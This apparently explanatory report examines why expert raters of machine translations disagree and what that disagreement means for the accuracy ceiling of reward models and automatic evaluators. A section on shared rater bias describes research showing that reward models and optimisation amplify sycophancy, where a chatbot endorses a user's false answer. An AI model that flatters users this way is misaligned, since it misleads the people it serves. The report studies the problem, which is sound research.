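Riley and colleagues asked professionals to check MQM annotations of news translations. Three raters first marked each document. One then reviewed their own marks, while the other two reviewed each other's. Reviewers were not told whose marks they were reviewing, and they could delete, change or add marks. The table gives each action as a percentage of the original number of marks.

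| | Own marks, Chinese–English | Own marks, English–German | Colleague's marks, Chinese–English | Colleague's marks, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 10.9 | 10.2 | 25.3 | 20.9 |
| Changed | 7.8 | 6.4 | 12.8 | 11.7 |
| Kept | 81.3 | 83.4 | 61.9 | 67.3 |
| Added | 30.1 | 41.0 | 59.2 | 54.6 |

Raters who reviewed their own work often found errors they had missed but seldom decided that an earlier mark was wrong, adding three to four times as many marks as they deleted. They kept more than 80% of their marks unchanged, whereas the MQM raters in the study by Kocmi and colleagues, who started again from an unmarked text, marked fewer than a third of the same places. The two studies used different raters, but the contrast suggests that people often fail to notice errors they would accept if someone pointed them out.

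Deletions are better evidence of differing opinions than additions, because the reviewer has seen the mark and rejected it. Reviewers deleted 21% to 25% of a colleague's marks. They would have deleted about 10% of their own, so differences between people account for roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. Additions are harder to interpret, because the colleague did not necessarily miss those errors.

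The deletions could understate disagreement if reviewers tend to trust marks that are already there. To test this, Riley and colleagues planted false errors in one document for each language pair. They randomly picked one or two words that none of the three raters had marked and labelled them as a major error. Reviewers should have removed nearly all of these, but on average they left 12.8% unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German. The medians were lower (8.8% and 13.5%) because a few raters kept far more than the rest, including one English–German rater who kept 78.8%. A reviewer who leaves a colleague's mark in place therefore may not agree with it.

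Reviewing also made separate raters agree more. The researchers compared marks that one rater had made and then reviewed with marks that a second rater had made and a third had reviewed. Nobody had worked on both sets, so copying can't explain the increase. Pairwise ranking agreement rose from about 0.53 to 0.57 for Chinese–English and from about 0.57 to 0.65 for English–German. The overlap in highlighted characters also rose, although some of that increase may be due to chance, because reviewers had highlighted more text.

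So missed errors explain part of the original disagreement, but after a second look, raters still disagreed on more than a third of the pairs.

### Comparing translations side by side

A rater who sees only one translation at a time can mark an error in the first and overlook the same error in the second. The second then looks better, although both contain the error.

Song and colleagues measured how consistently raters mark an error when it appears in two translations. The same three professionals judged each translation in three formats: alone with MQM error marking, side by side with MQM, and side by side with only a preference. When raters judged translations alone and marked an error in wording that both translations shared, they marked it in both only 27% of the time for Chinese–English and 45% for English–German. Side by side, the figures rose to 68% and 79%.

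As a result, the share of pairs with tied scores rose from 7% to 17% for Chinese–English and from 7% to 12% for English–German. Some of the preferences that developers could extract from ordinary MQM scores must therefore come from uneven marking rather than differences in quality.

Side-by-side marking also changed which errors raters marked. In Chinese–English, they marked 3,027 major accuracy errors, up from 2,120 when they saw each translation alone, but only 1,572 minor style errors, down from 3,678. Raters had sometimes put the same error in a different category, but when the researchers checked 50 segments from one system, they also found many accuracy errors that raters had not marked at all the first time. Seeing a second translation seems to draw raters' attention to changes in meaning, perhaps because when two versions contradict each other, they have to work out which is right.

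To compare agreement across the three formats, the researchers reduced every judgement to better, worse or equal and calculated Krippendorff's alpha.

| | Alone, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, preference only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Side-by-side marking clearly helped in English–German and made little difference in Chinese–English. All the agreement figures are low, partly because the researchers paired systems of similar quality. The benefit of the new format is also uncertain because the raters marked each translation on its own in 2023 and side by side in 2024, when they had more practice and had already seen the texts. The researchers also excluded one Chinese–English rater who marked far more errors than the others, which removed about 40% of the segments. In discussing limitations,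 they say that neither side-by-side format significantly increased agreement among experts.

Two other studies found modest benefits from showing raters several translations at once. In *Beyond Prompts*, a study by Yandex researchers, bilingual raters without translation training saw either one translation at a time or two. They found 32% of the errors that experts had marked when shown one, and 39% when shown two. When Zouhar and colleagues showed professionals one, two, three or four translations at once, the average difference between two raters' scores was 20.0, 19.0, 17.0 and 19.0 points respectively. They recommend showing three, which also cut the time per translation by 31%, but agreement didn't improve steadily as the number of translations grew.

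### Asking only for a preference

The last column of the table above matters most for reward models, because developers usually collect their training data as plain preferences. Asking for a plain preference raised alpha by only 0.02 in Chinese–English and by less than 0.01 in English–German, compared with having raters mark errors in each translation separately.

When Song and colleagues dropped the error marking used in MQM studies and asked the same professionals which translation was better, the professionals disagreed nearly as much. This suggests that the MQM scheme itself isn't the main cause of the low agreement.

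Song and colleagues suggest that a plain preference is harder to give consistently than a list of errors. To state a preference, the rater has to weigh accuracy, style and everything else at once, and may weigh them differently next time. If raters mark errors first, they have to commit to particular faults, which a fixed formula then weights.

The effect of length fits this explanation. In English–German, alpha for plain preferences was 0.31 on the shortest third of segments and 0.16 on the longest third, which averaged about 130 words. With side-by-side error marking, alpha fell only from 0.36 to 0.28. The pattern was less regular in Chinese–English, where medium-length segments had the lowest alpha for plain preferences. If length makes preferences less reliable, this is a concern for chatbot training, where outputs are often longer than 130 words.

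The formats also differed in which translation won. Ordinary MQM scores and plain preferences gave the same verdict on only 55% of pairs, although the same three people had judged the same translations. Random verdicts with the same rates of ties would have matched on about 40%. Side-by-side MQM matched plain preferences on 63%. A preference label therefore depends partly on how the developer asked for it.

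Plain preferences, however, took about 60% less time per translation than ordinary MQM, while side-by-side marking took about 20% more. A translator can therefore give roughly three plain preferences in the time one side-by-side annotation takes.

### Giving clearer instructions

Raters may also disagree because they interpret the task differently. The original ESA guidelines explain four points on the 100-point scale: 0, 33, 66 and 100. Zouhar and colleagues replaced them with five bands, each describing how much work the translation would need. A score of 65 to 80, for example, means it "needs light proofreading". They also added a tutorial and limited scores to multiples of five.

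In a small test on four sets of translations, the average difference between two raters' scores fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points. The difference between one rater's two scores for the same translation hardly changed, from 5.9 to 5.5. This would fit with raters having read the scale differently before, since better descriptions give raters a common scale without making each one more consistent. But the new instructions may also have made raters more thorough, as they marked 3.5 errors per segment instead of 2.8.

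Discussion among raters can also raise agreement. In *Fine-grained Human Evaluation of Transformer and Recurrent Approaches to Neural Machine Translation* (2020), a study of English-to-Chinese translation, MQM agreement rose notably after the raters discussed their disagreements on a practice set. Yan and colleagues held two such rounds before their main annotation, but kappa still averaged only about 0.35. Discussion can also raise agreement without improving judgement, because raters may settle on arbitrary conventions, such as always highlighting the whole verb.

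The benefit of simplifying the marking scheme is less clear. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* reports a span F1 between human raters of 0.45 in WMT's 2025 ESA data, where raters don't have to choose error categories, and 0.51 in its 2023 MQM data, where they do. Span F1 was also lower in the ESA data for major errors (0.32) and for minor ones (0.23). The two data sets cover different languages and used different raters, so this doesn't show that ESA makes agreement worse. But it gives little reason to think that choosing categories kept raters from finding the same errors.

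### More time and better-qualified raters

Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025), at Yandex and Together AI, suspected that much evaluation data came from people who worked too fast. For *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, they recruited 13 professional translators with degrees in linguistics or translation, tested and interviewed them, and let them work without time pressure. The study used a new scheme, RATE, with fewer categories than MQM, five severity levels, and separate scores for accuracy and fluency.

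The professionals judged eight Russian translations of each of about 500 English passages. The researchers compared the professionals' marks with ESA marks from WMT's own campaign and from in-house raters, who were native Russian speakers with advanced English but were not required to have translation training.

| Raters | Scheme | Median time per segment | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
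| WMT campaign raters | ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| In-house bilinguals | ESA | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional linguists | RATE | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

The WMT raters marked only 21% of the errors the professionals found, while the professionals marked 90% of the errors the WMT raters found. The 90% figure is probably too high, because the calculation counts a segment as fully covered if the WMT raters marked nothing in it. Someone who spends half a minute on a paragraph will probably miss much of what another person finds in six minutes, and a measure of agreement counts each missed error as a disagreement.

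The professionals may also have marked more errors because RATE has a level for negligible or debatable ones, but those made up only 0.33 of their 4.66 errors per segment. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of the raters and the scheme, because they changed both at once. The comparison between the two ESA groups is cleaner because the scheme was almost the same, and the in-house bilinguals still marked five times as many errors as the WMT raters. Popov and colleagues conclude that the choice of raters may matter even more than the scheme.

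The extra errors made it easier to tell the systems apart. When the researchers converted the marks to MQM scores, the professionals' scores separated all eight sets of translations at a statistically significant level, while the WMT marks separated them into only four distinguishable groups.

Only one professional marked each segment in the RATE data, so those marks don't show whether another thorough expert would agree. *Beyond Prompts* had three professional linguists, drawn from a pool of 35, judge each of 600 English–Russian translations with RATE. The linguists had all attended a training session where they discussed difficult cases. They saw two translations of each source and took a median of 14 minutes per segment. The researchers compared one expert with each of the other two, then compared less qualified raters with the same two experts.

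| Raters compared with the two experts | Span F1 | Share of experts' serious errors found | Agreement on the better translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third expert | 0.455 | 65.3% | 75.3% |
| Bilinguals, side by side | 0.428 | 55.7% | 68.0% |
| Bilinguals, one translation at a time | 0.377 | 49.8% | 65.0% |
| WMT campaign raters | 0.206 | 26.6% | 42.7% |

These experts worked under about the best conditions in any of the studies, yet more than half of the errors that one expert marked were not marked by another. Differences in exactly what text they highlighted explain only a little of this. When a language model matched marks that described the same error, even if their boundaries differed, F1 rose to just 0.53. However, the researchers had chosen good translations that were difficult to tell apart, so experts would probably agree more on an ordinary sample.

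Experts agreed more on which translation was best. They agreed 75.3% of the time, which is about halfway between the 50% expected by chance and perfect agreement, if we ignore ties. These verdicts came from adding up the errors. When the experts scored accuracy and fluency directly, their rankings agreed less, at 67.3% and 70.0%. Song and colleagues likewise found that raters agreed more when they marked errors side by side than when they only gave a preference.

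Expertise affected how many serious errors raters caught more than how many errors they marked in common. When raters saw two translations at once, the untrained bilinguals' span F1 was within three points of the experts', but the share of serious errors they found was ten percentage points lower.

An earlier study, *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020), also found mixed evidence that translators agree with each other more than non-translators do. For English to German, kappa was 0.33 among translators and 0.27 among non-translators, but for English to Russian it was 0.24 in both groups. For German to English, two translators had a kappa of 0.32 with each other and only 0.11 and 0.13 with a non-translator. Translators may share a professional standard, but because the comparison included only one non-translator, the gap may instead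 reflect that person's judgments.

### Missing a serious error or underrating it

*Beyond Prompts* also suggests that experts disagree more about which serious errors exist than about how serious they are. RATE grades severity from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 4 and 5 as serious. Another expert marked 65.3% of these errors, giving 54.0% a severity of at least 3 and 11.3% a severity of 1 or 2. The other 34.7% were left unmarked, about three times the share that received a 1 or 2.

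This comparison is lenient about severity because it treats a 3 as close enough to a 4 or 5. Converting RATE marks to MQM turns a 3 into a minor error and a 4 into a major one. Some of the errors in the 54.0% would therefore count as disagreements in an MQM score, so 11.3% understates the effect of differing severities.

The second expert may also have noticed some of the unmarked errors and thought them acceptable. The researchers didn't show the experts each other's marks, so we don't know how many they would have accepted. Riley and colleagues' reviewers deleted only a fifth to a quarter of a colleague's marks, which suggests that experts more often leave errors unmarked because they miss them. But some of those reviewers accepted error marks that the researchers had placed at random.

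## What disagreement does to the best score a reward model can reach

Developers usually test a reward model on preference labels held out from training, and count how often it scores the rater's preferred output higher. If raters disagree, no model can match all of them. The ceiling, which is the highest score a perfect predictor could get, is usually higher than the rate at which two raters agree with each other, though many researchers assume the two are equal. Under that assumption, no reward model could score above 62% on the translation pairs in Yan and colleagues' preliminary test, because two experts agreed on only 62% of them.

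### Why agreement between raters is not the ceiling

Suppose seven in ten qualified raters prefer the first of two outputs. A perfect predictor always picks the output that most raters prefer, so it matches a randomly chosen rater 70% of the time. Two randomly chosen raters match if both prefer the first output (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) or both prefer the second (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), so they match 58% of the time. The predictor does better because it never picks the output that the minority prefers, whereas a randomly chosen rater does so 30% of the time.

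In general, if a share $m$ of raters favours the more popular output, the predictor matches one rater with probability $m$, and two raters match each other with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$. The predictor's advantage is

$$m - \left[m^2 + (1-m)^2\right] = (2m-1)(1-m)$$

Since $m$ is at least one half, this is never negative. It is zero only when raters are unanimous or evenly split.

A real test contains many pairs with different values of $m$. If two raters agree on an average share $A$ of them, then

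$$A \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

The ceiling equals $A$ if raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the others. It reaches the upper limit if every pair divides raters in the same proportion. For any other mixture, the ceiling is between $A$ and the upper limit.

The Cover–Hart inequality, a result from 1967, limits how well a reward model can predict the labels of raters who disagree. *On the Cover-Hart Inequality* (Gneiting, 2012) explains it as a guessing game. Bob predicts an observation after seeing one earlier observation, while Alice may look at as many as she likes. For a wide class of ways to count errors, Alice can at best halve Bob's error. A rater whose label is used to predict another rater's is in Bob's position, and the best possible predictor is in Alice's. If raters disagree on 30% of pairs, that predictor must be wrong at least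 15% of the time. With only two possible answers, the minimum rises to about 18%.

For numerical scores, disagreement between raters exactly determines the smallest squared error a model can reach. *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (Gottschling, Gawlikowski and Caprio, 2026) shows that this minimum is half the average squared difference between two independent labels of the same item. A developer who trains a model to predict translation scores can therefore calculate the limit directly from pairs of raters, but a developer who has only preference labels can calculate just a range for it.

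Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) found the mistaken claim that agreement between raters limits a model's performance in well-cited papers, university lectures and a standard textbook's slides. For *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, they simulated two raters who labelled items with some randomness, and trained a simple model on 1,000 of their labels. The model's F1 averaged 0.67 against the raters, compared with 0.58 for the raters against each other. A model could still beat the raters' agreement when the two raters had different thresholds for a positive label, but it could fall short if it lacked information that they used. Agreement predicted the model's performance, with a correlation of 0.48 across simulations, which may be why people take it for a limit.

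Real evaluators also exceed this supposed limit. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people who labelled images had an average weighted kappa of 0.53 with each other, and an automatic evaluator had 0.73 with their majority verdict. Most of that lead comes from comparing the evaluator with the majority verdict, which is steadier than one person's labels. The evaluator's kappa with each person separately was between 0.53 and 0.58.

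### A supposed upper bound of 71.4%

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses expert preferences between long research reports written by AI systems. Three experts from a pool of 16, all with at least a master's degree, judged each of 5,651 pairs and could not declare a tie. The researchers had kept the two best reports for each query, so many choices were difficult. Any two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs.

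Lv and colleagues then trained a model to write a weighted list of criteria for each query, and had another language model score the reports by those criteria. The experts preferred the higher-scoring report in 65.68% of test pairs. The researchers call 71.4% a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels, and conclude that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs rather than the model's limited ability.

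By the formula above, the ceiling against a single expert's label lies between 71.4% and 82.7%. But the test didn't use single experts' labels. It used the majority vote on each pair, which changes the calculation again. A majority of three favours the more popular report with probability

$$m^3 + 3m^2(1-m)$$

because either all three experts choose it or exactly two do. If 82.7% of experts favour one report, the majority of three favours it 92.1% of the time. The table shows three mixtures of pairs that would all produce the observed agreement.

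| How the pool of experts divides | Two experts agree | Ceiling against one expert | Ceiling against a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous on 42.8% of pairs, evenly split on the rest | 71.4% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Unanimous on 31.9% of pairs, 70 to 30 on the rest | 71.4% | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| 82.7 to 17.3 on every pair | 71.4% | 82.7% | 92.1% |

So the model's score could be 6 points below the ceiling or 26. If the gap is 6 points, Lv and colleagues are right that little room remains, but if it is 26, the model has covered little more than a third of the distance from random guessing to the best possible score. The test set has only about 570 pairs, so sampling error alone could also move the score by about four points in either direction.

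Three votes per pair can't show which mixture is right. They can only split 3–0 or 2–1, and all three mixtures predict a 3–0 split on about 57% of pairs, close to the 57.8% that Lv and colleagues report. Four or more votes per pair would begin to distinguish the mixtures.

Before starting work, each expert had to match at least 80% of the labels that the researchers had agreed on for 20 practice pairs, and anyone who later fell below 80% on hidden check pairs had to stop and retrain. In the first mixture, no expert could consistently reach 80% on typical pairs. This is indirect evidence for a higher ceiling, unless the researchers chose unusually clear pairs for the checks. Agreement also varied by topic, with a kappa of 0.50 for law and 0.35 for the arts, so the last row of the table can't be exactly right, but differences of that size barely lower the ceiling.

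A better check would be to report the model's accuracy separately for 3–0 and 2–1 votes. In the first mixture, experts are evenly split on every pair that gets a 2–1 vote, so no model could beat 50% on those pairs. In the last mixture, a perfect predictor would get 82.7% on them. If a model scored well above 50% on the 2–1 pairs, the true ceiling would have to be higher than 71.4%.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, recommend reporting results by level of agreement because an overall average can make a weak model look as good as an expert. They compared AI models and three radiologists with the majority verdict of five other radiologists on chest X-rays. On average, the three radiologists matched the verdict 95% of the time when the five agreed and 63% when the five split 3–2. In detecting medical devices such as tubes, the models scored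 more than 20 F1 points below the radiologists on the unanimous cases and slightly above them on the split ones.

Elangovan and colleagues also calculate that if 60% of experts choose the majority answer on each item, another expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of matching it on at least 80 of 100 items. This limit applies to an expert whose answers vary as much as the others' do, but a model that has learned which answer most experts prefer can do better.

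### Verdicts with a third option

The formula above does not apply when raters can also call two outputs equal, as they can in many preference studies. For instance, Song and colleagues' alpha of 0.24 for plain English–German preferences covers three verdicts (better, worse and equal). With two equally common verdicts, the same alpha would mean 62% agreement and a ceiling of at most 74.5%, but neither figure follows when there are three.

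Chance agreement depends on how often raters use each verdict, so an alpha of 0.24 means that two raters agree on 49% of pairs if the three verdicts are equally common, but on 57% if only 7% of verdicts are ties. If researchers count "better" against "equal" as a smaller disagreement than "better" against "worse", they can't calculate the rate of agreement from alpha even if they know how common each verdict is.

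With three possible verdicts, even the raw agreement rate is a less precise guide to a reward model's ceiling than it is with two. If raters split 60–40 between two of the verdicts and nobody chooses the third, two raters agree 52% of the time. The same is true if 69% choose one verdict and the rest divide evenly between the other two. The ceiling is 60% in the first case and 69% in the second.

Reward models almost never give two outputs exactly the same score, so they get nearly all ties wrong if the test includes them. If the developer removes ties, the remaining pairs are probably clearer, and agreement measured on the full set no longer applies to them.

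*TripScore* (2025), a study of AI travel planning, calculates a ceiling from how often raters agreed when choosing among three verdicts. On average, two raters agreed on 71.69% of pairs. The calculation assumes that each pair has one true verdict, that every rater gives it with the same probability, and that errors fall equally on the other two verdicts. Under those assumptions, a rater is right 83.9% of the time. As a check, the same assumptions closely predict how often all three raters agreed, which was 59.0%.

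This check doesn't rule out a lower ceiling. Suppose that raters are unanimous on 48% of pairs, evenly split between two verdicts on 39%, and evenly split among all three on 13%. Two raters would again agree on about 71.7% of pairs, and all three on about 59%. But the ceiling would be only 71.7%, because no model could predict the evenly split verdicts better than chance. The conversion therefore depends on the assumption that all pairs are equally difficult.

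### Estimating a ceiling from a few labels

Averaging the winning output's share of the votes across all pairs in the test gives too high a ceiling when each pair has few votes. On a pair that splits raters evenly, three votes always produce a winner with at least two thirds of the votes, and the winner's share averages 75%. *TASTE* (2026), a study of designers' preferences, uses this method with five votes per pair and calculates a ceiling of 0.741. On the deep-research data, the method would give a ceiling of 86% against a single expert, which is above the highest value that the experts' agreement allows.

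More labels per pair reduce this bias. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that with two possible answers, the bias can shrink much faster than earlier work suggested, depending on how clearly the two kinds of item differ.

They also warn against replacing votes with estimated probabilities just because those probabilities are calibrated (events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time). In an extreme case, if all raters prefer the first output on half of the pairs and the second output on the other half, an estimate of 50% for every pair is perfectly calibrated. Anyone who relied on those estimates would conclude that no model could beat guessing, although a perfect predictor would score 100%.

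Another approach is to measure agreement between two groups of raters. *UrbanAlign* (2026) uses public votes on which of two city scenes looks safer, livelier or more boring. For each pair, the method splits the voters into two random groups and checks whether their majority verdicts match. Over 100 random splits, they matched 83.5% of the time on average. For safety, they matched 81.6% of the time, and the study suggests that this category is solved because the model scored 81.8%. But agreement between two groups is not a ceiling, and neither is agreement between two people. Both groups' verdicts contain some chance variation, so a perfect predictor would match either group at least as often as the groups match each other.

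Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, splits raters for a different purpose, using one group's labels to estimate the ceiling and the other's to test the model. If the same labels were used for both, chance patterns in the votes would affect both the ceiling and the model's score, which could make a model appear to beat the best possible score. Inoshita also keeps tests against a random rater separate from tests against a majority vote, because their ceilings differ.

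In that study's main data set, about 3.4 raters per text label the emotions it expresses. With seven broad emotion classes, estimates of the lowest possible error rate range from 25.8% to 39.1%, depending on the method. Across all the variants Inoshita tried, unavoidable error made up between 38% and 103% of the tested model's total error. A share above 100% is impossible, so at least one estimate must be wrong. The only claim that held in every check was that at least about a third of the model's error was unavoidable. With three labels per item, even careful methods can show that some error is unavoidable without showing how close a model is to the lowest possible error rate.

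### When the errors are random

Disagreement among raters lowers the best score a developer can measure, but it doesn't necessarily limit what the reward model learns. If raters make independent mistakes and are right more often than wrong, most labels still favour the better output. With enough labels, the model can learn to rank outputs correctly. Its test score will still be low because the test labels contain the same kind of mistakes.

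Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested this with a large reward model in place of human raters. They treated its scores as the truth, added random errors to its preferences, and trained smaller reward models on the result. The errors reversed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, so even an exact copy of the large model would have matched only 66.4% of them.

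Yet the smaller models still improved with more data, in nearly the same pattern as models trained on error-free labels. The fit was slightly looser, and Aouad and colleagues suspect that the errors take more comparisons to average out. Two raters who made mistakes at this rate would agree on 55% to 66% of pairs. The 62% agreement among Yan and colleagues' translators is within that range, so low agreement alone doesn't make labels useless for training.

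The experiment may understate the harm that real labeling errors do. Its errors followed the Bradley–Terry formula, so they were most common when the two outputs were almost equally good and a wrong label did little harm. A translator who overlooks a serious mistranslation can label a much worse output as the better one.

Random errors also matter more when developers optimise hard against the reward. Choosing the better-scoring of two outputs is light optimisation. Choosing the best of thousands, or training a model for a long time to raise its score, is much heavier. The harder the search, the more likely it is to find outputs whose scores are too high by mistake. Aouad and colleagues derive an approximate limit on the improvement in true quality:

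$$\text{gain} \;\lesssim\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is how much true quality varies between outputs, $K$ measures how far optimisation moves the system from its starting behaviour, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. While $K$ is small, more optimisation helps. Once $K$ passes $\log(pM)$, the data can't support further gain, and true quality may fall. Supporting each extra unit of $K$ takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons. A developer can therefore deal with random errors by collecting more labels or by stopping optimisation earlier.

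### When raters share a bias

More labels don't help if most raters make the same mistake, because the reward model learns to treat the mistake as quality. If the raters also agree closely, the ceiling on the model's score is high, and the model scores well on the test despite having learned the mistake.

One example is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses a case with unlimited preference data, where random errors have no effect. If, on average, raters' preferences favour answers that agree with the user, and the reward model can represent those preferences accurately, it will score such answers higher. The average depends on the strength of each preference, so a few very strong preferences for the truth can outweigh many slight ones for agreement.

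Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a false answer. For each question, they compared 64 responses that endorsed the error with 64 that corrected it. The endorsements scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of questions. They then had a chatbot write many responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where endorsements had scored higher and fell on the rest.

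The experiment shows that the rewards were biased, but it doesn't trace the bias to particular raters. It also shows that optimising the same reward can help on some questions and hurt on others. If the raters share a bias, no level of optimisation is safe on the affected questions, even when the reward model fits the raters perfectly.

Translators may have biases of this kind. Song and colleagues' Chinese–English raters marked far fewer major accuracy errors when they saw translations one at a time than when they saw them side by side. If viewing translations singly leads most raters to miss changes in meaning but still notice awkward style, labels from that format will train a reward model to overvalue smoothness. Adding raters who work the same way would make the labels more consistent without removing the bias.

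Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, describe the difference mathematically for developers who combine a few human labels with many AI-generated ones. In a simplified version, the expected squared error is

$$B^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $B$ is the bias of the label source, $\sigma^2$ is the random variation of a single label, and $n$ is the number of labels. If $B$ is 0.1 and $\sigma$ is 1, then 100 labels give an error of 0.02. Ten thousand labels bring it down only to 0.0101, because nearly all of what remains is bias.

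Their method estimates the AI labeller's bias by comparing its labels with human labels, and gives the human labels more weight when that bias is large. This works because they treat human labels as correct. When the experts share a bias, the developer needs another standard to detect it, such as deliberately planted errors or checkable facts.

### When raters want different things

Some raters disagree because they have different standards, which each may apply consistently. In the 2021 study by Freitag and colleagues, two raters were equally strict, but one penalised awkward style and the other penalised inaccuracy. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the usual training procedure for such a group, in which the developer pools all the preferences and fits a single reward to them, even though each rater has a separate scale of value.

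A reward model trained on the pooled preferences of raters who disagree may learn a ranking that none of them holds. Suppose translation A is accurate but stiff, B reads very well but contains a small error, and C reads fairly well but contains a worse error. Half of the raters care most about accuracy and rank them A, B, C. The other half care most about style and rank them B, C, A. The raters split evenly on A against B and on A against C, and all of them prefer B to C, so the model may rank them B, A, C.

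If the developer collects equally many labels for each pair and fits the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward ranks the translations B, A, C, an order that no rater holds. It also predicts that 68% of raters will prefer B to A, when only 50% do. B leads only because it always beats C. If the developer had collected labels only for A against B, the two would have received equal scores. The reward therefore depends partly on which translations the developer compared.

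Collecting more labels would make the estimate of this reward more precise, but would not bring it closer to either group's preferences. A model given each rater's group could predict every one of these preferences, so the reward model's score is limited here only because it is not given this information. If the disagreement came from purely random errors, identifying the rater would not help.

Hard optimisation makes the compromise more one-sided. Suppose 55% of raters prefer A's style of translation and 45% prefer B's, which puts the fitted scores only 0.2 apart. If a system starts out producing both styles equally often, light optimisation against this reward might lead it to produce A's style 55% of the time, roughly matching the raters. In the standard formula for this kind of training, making the optimisation twenty times stronger raises that share to 98%, so the 45% of experts who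 prefer B's style would almost always get the translation they like less.

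## Automatic evaluators that match or beat human raters

An automatic evaluator can match one rater's labels more often than a second human rater does, so outscoring human raters does not necessarily make it a better judge of translation. It may only have learned the habits of the people who made the test labels. Comparisons that score people and programs against the same expert labels give some evidence of whether the evaluator judges better or has only learned those habits.

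### Ranking raters and evaluators together

WMT ranks automatic evaluators by how closely they match expert ratings. Its rankings usually left out human raters, so it was hard to tell whether a score of 58% was good or bad. *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025) added human raters to the rankings. It took test sets from 2020 to 2024 that several groups of raters had judged, used one group's MQM scores as the standard, and ranked the other groups alongside the automatic evaluators.

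The groups must not share members, because people tend to agree with themselves. In the 2020 English–German data from Freitag and colleagues, six professionals produced three scores per translation, and the same person could give the first score on one document and the second on another. Proietti and colleagues divided the six into three separate groups and kept only the segments that all three groups had judged, which left 681 of the 1,418 segments.

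The researchers used two measures. Soft pairwise accuracy compares rankings of whole systems. For each pair of systems, it takes the statistical confidence that the first is better, once from the standard's scores and once from the evaluator's, and subtracts the difference between the two from 1. If the standard gives 0.95 and the evaluator 0.70, the evaluator gets 0.75 for that pair, even though both favour the same system. The other measure, pairwise ranking agreement, checks whether the evaluator and the standard rank translations of the same segment the same way. Many automatic evaluators give scores with several decimals and almost never produce a tie, so the researchers treated two scores as equal if they differed by less than a threshold set separately for each evaluator.

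The table gives some of the English–German results, in percent.

| Year | Rater group or evaluator | Ranking systems | Ranking translations of one segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Second MQM group | 96.5 | 58.9 |
| 2020 | Third MQM group | 90.4 | 56.8 |
| 2020 | BLEURT-20 (automatic) | 85.5 | 51.7 |
| 2023 | Second MQM group | 93.2 | 57.7 |
| 2023 | Third MQM group | 93.5 | 58.4 |
| 2023 | Fourth MQM group | 88.9 | 46.7 |
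| 2023 | GEMBA-MQM (automatic) | 94.5 | 58.5 |
| 2023 | MetricX-23-QE-XXL (automatic) | 92.1 | 62.5 |

In the 2020 data, both MQM groups ranked single translations better than every automatic evaluator did. By 2023, MetricX, a language model trained on human ratings, was four to five points ahead of the second and third groups. It was nearly 16 points ahead of the fourth, whose MQM raters had missed about a quarter of the planted errors in the study by Kocmi and colleagues. The size of an evaluator's lead over "professional raters" therefore depends heavily on which professionals it is compared with.

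Proietti and colleagues think it is too early to claim that automatic evaluators have reached human level, and their data support that caution. The 2023 comparison has only 145 segments because it includes only those that every group judged. When they dropped the groups with the least data, the comparison grew to 376 segments, and MetricX's lead over the second MQM group shrank from 4.8 points to 1.1. Another evaluator, XCOMET-Ensemble, was 2.2 points ahead.

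The treatment of ties also puts human raters at a disadvantage. A threshold can turn two nearly equal scores into a tie, but it can't break a tie between two translations in which a rater found no errors. An automatic evaluator can therefore have about as many ties as the standard, while a human group keeps at least the ties it produced. The effect is extreme when the standard consists of ratings from 0 to 100, which seldom tie. Against that standard, three MQM groups scored between 42.2 and 48.9 on the 2023 segments, and a control that assigns random scores got 47.9. Since professional translators don't rate at random, the measure must account for most of their low scores.

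The tests may also have been too easy for the systems. In the 2024 English–Spanish data, professionals using ESA scored 63.8 on single segments, while an evaluator that measures only fluency, not whether the meaning is right, scored 66.4. Proietti and colleagues suspect that the translations differed mainly in small matters of fluency, which would give raters little chance to show that they also understand the source. Another control uses only the source text, so it gives every translation of a segment the same score. It reached 61.0, less than three points below the professionals.

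### Learning the raters instead of the task

An evaluator can also agree more closely with the labels by adapting to the people who made them. Proietti and colleagues report that Finkelstein and colleagues (2024) reached exceptionally high agreement with a test's labels by explicitly optimising their evaluator to match the raters.

In the 2021 study by Freitag and colleagues, rater 2 penalised awkward style heavily and rater 6 hardly marked it. Suppose these two judge 100 pairs of translations. In 70 pairs, one translation is plainly better and both raters prefer it. In the other 30, they must choose between a natural translation with a slip in meaning and a stiff but accurate one. Rater 2 always prefers the natural one, and rater 6 always prefers the accurate one.

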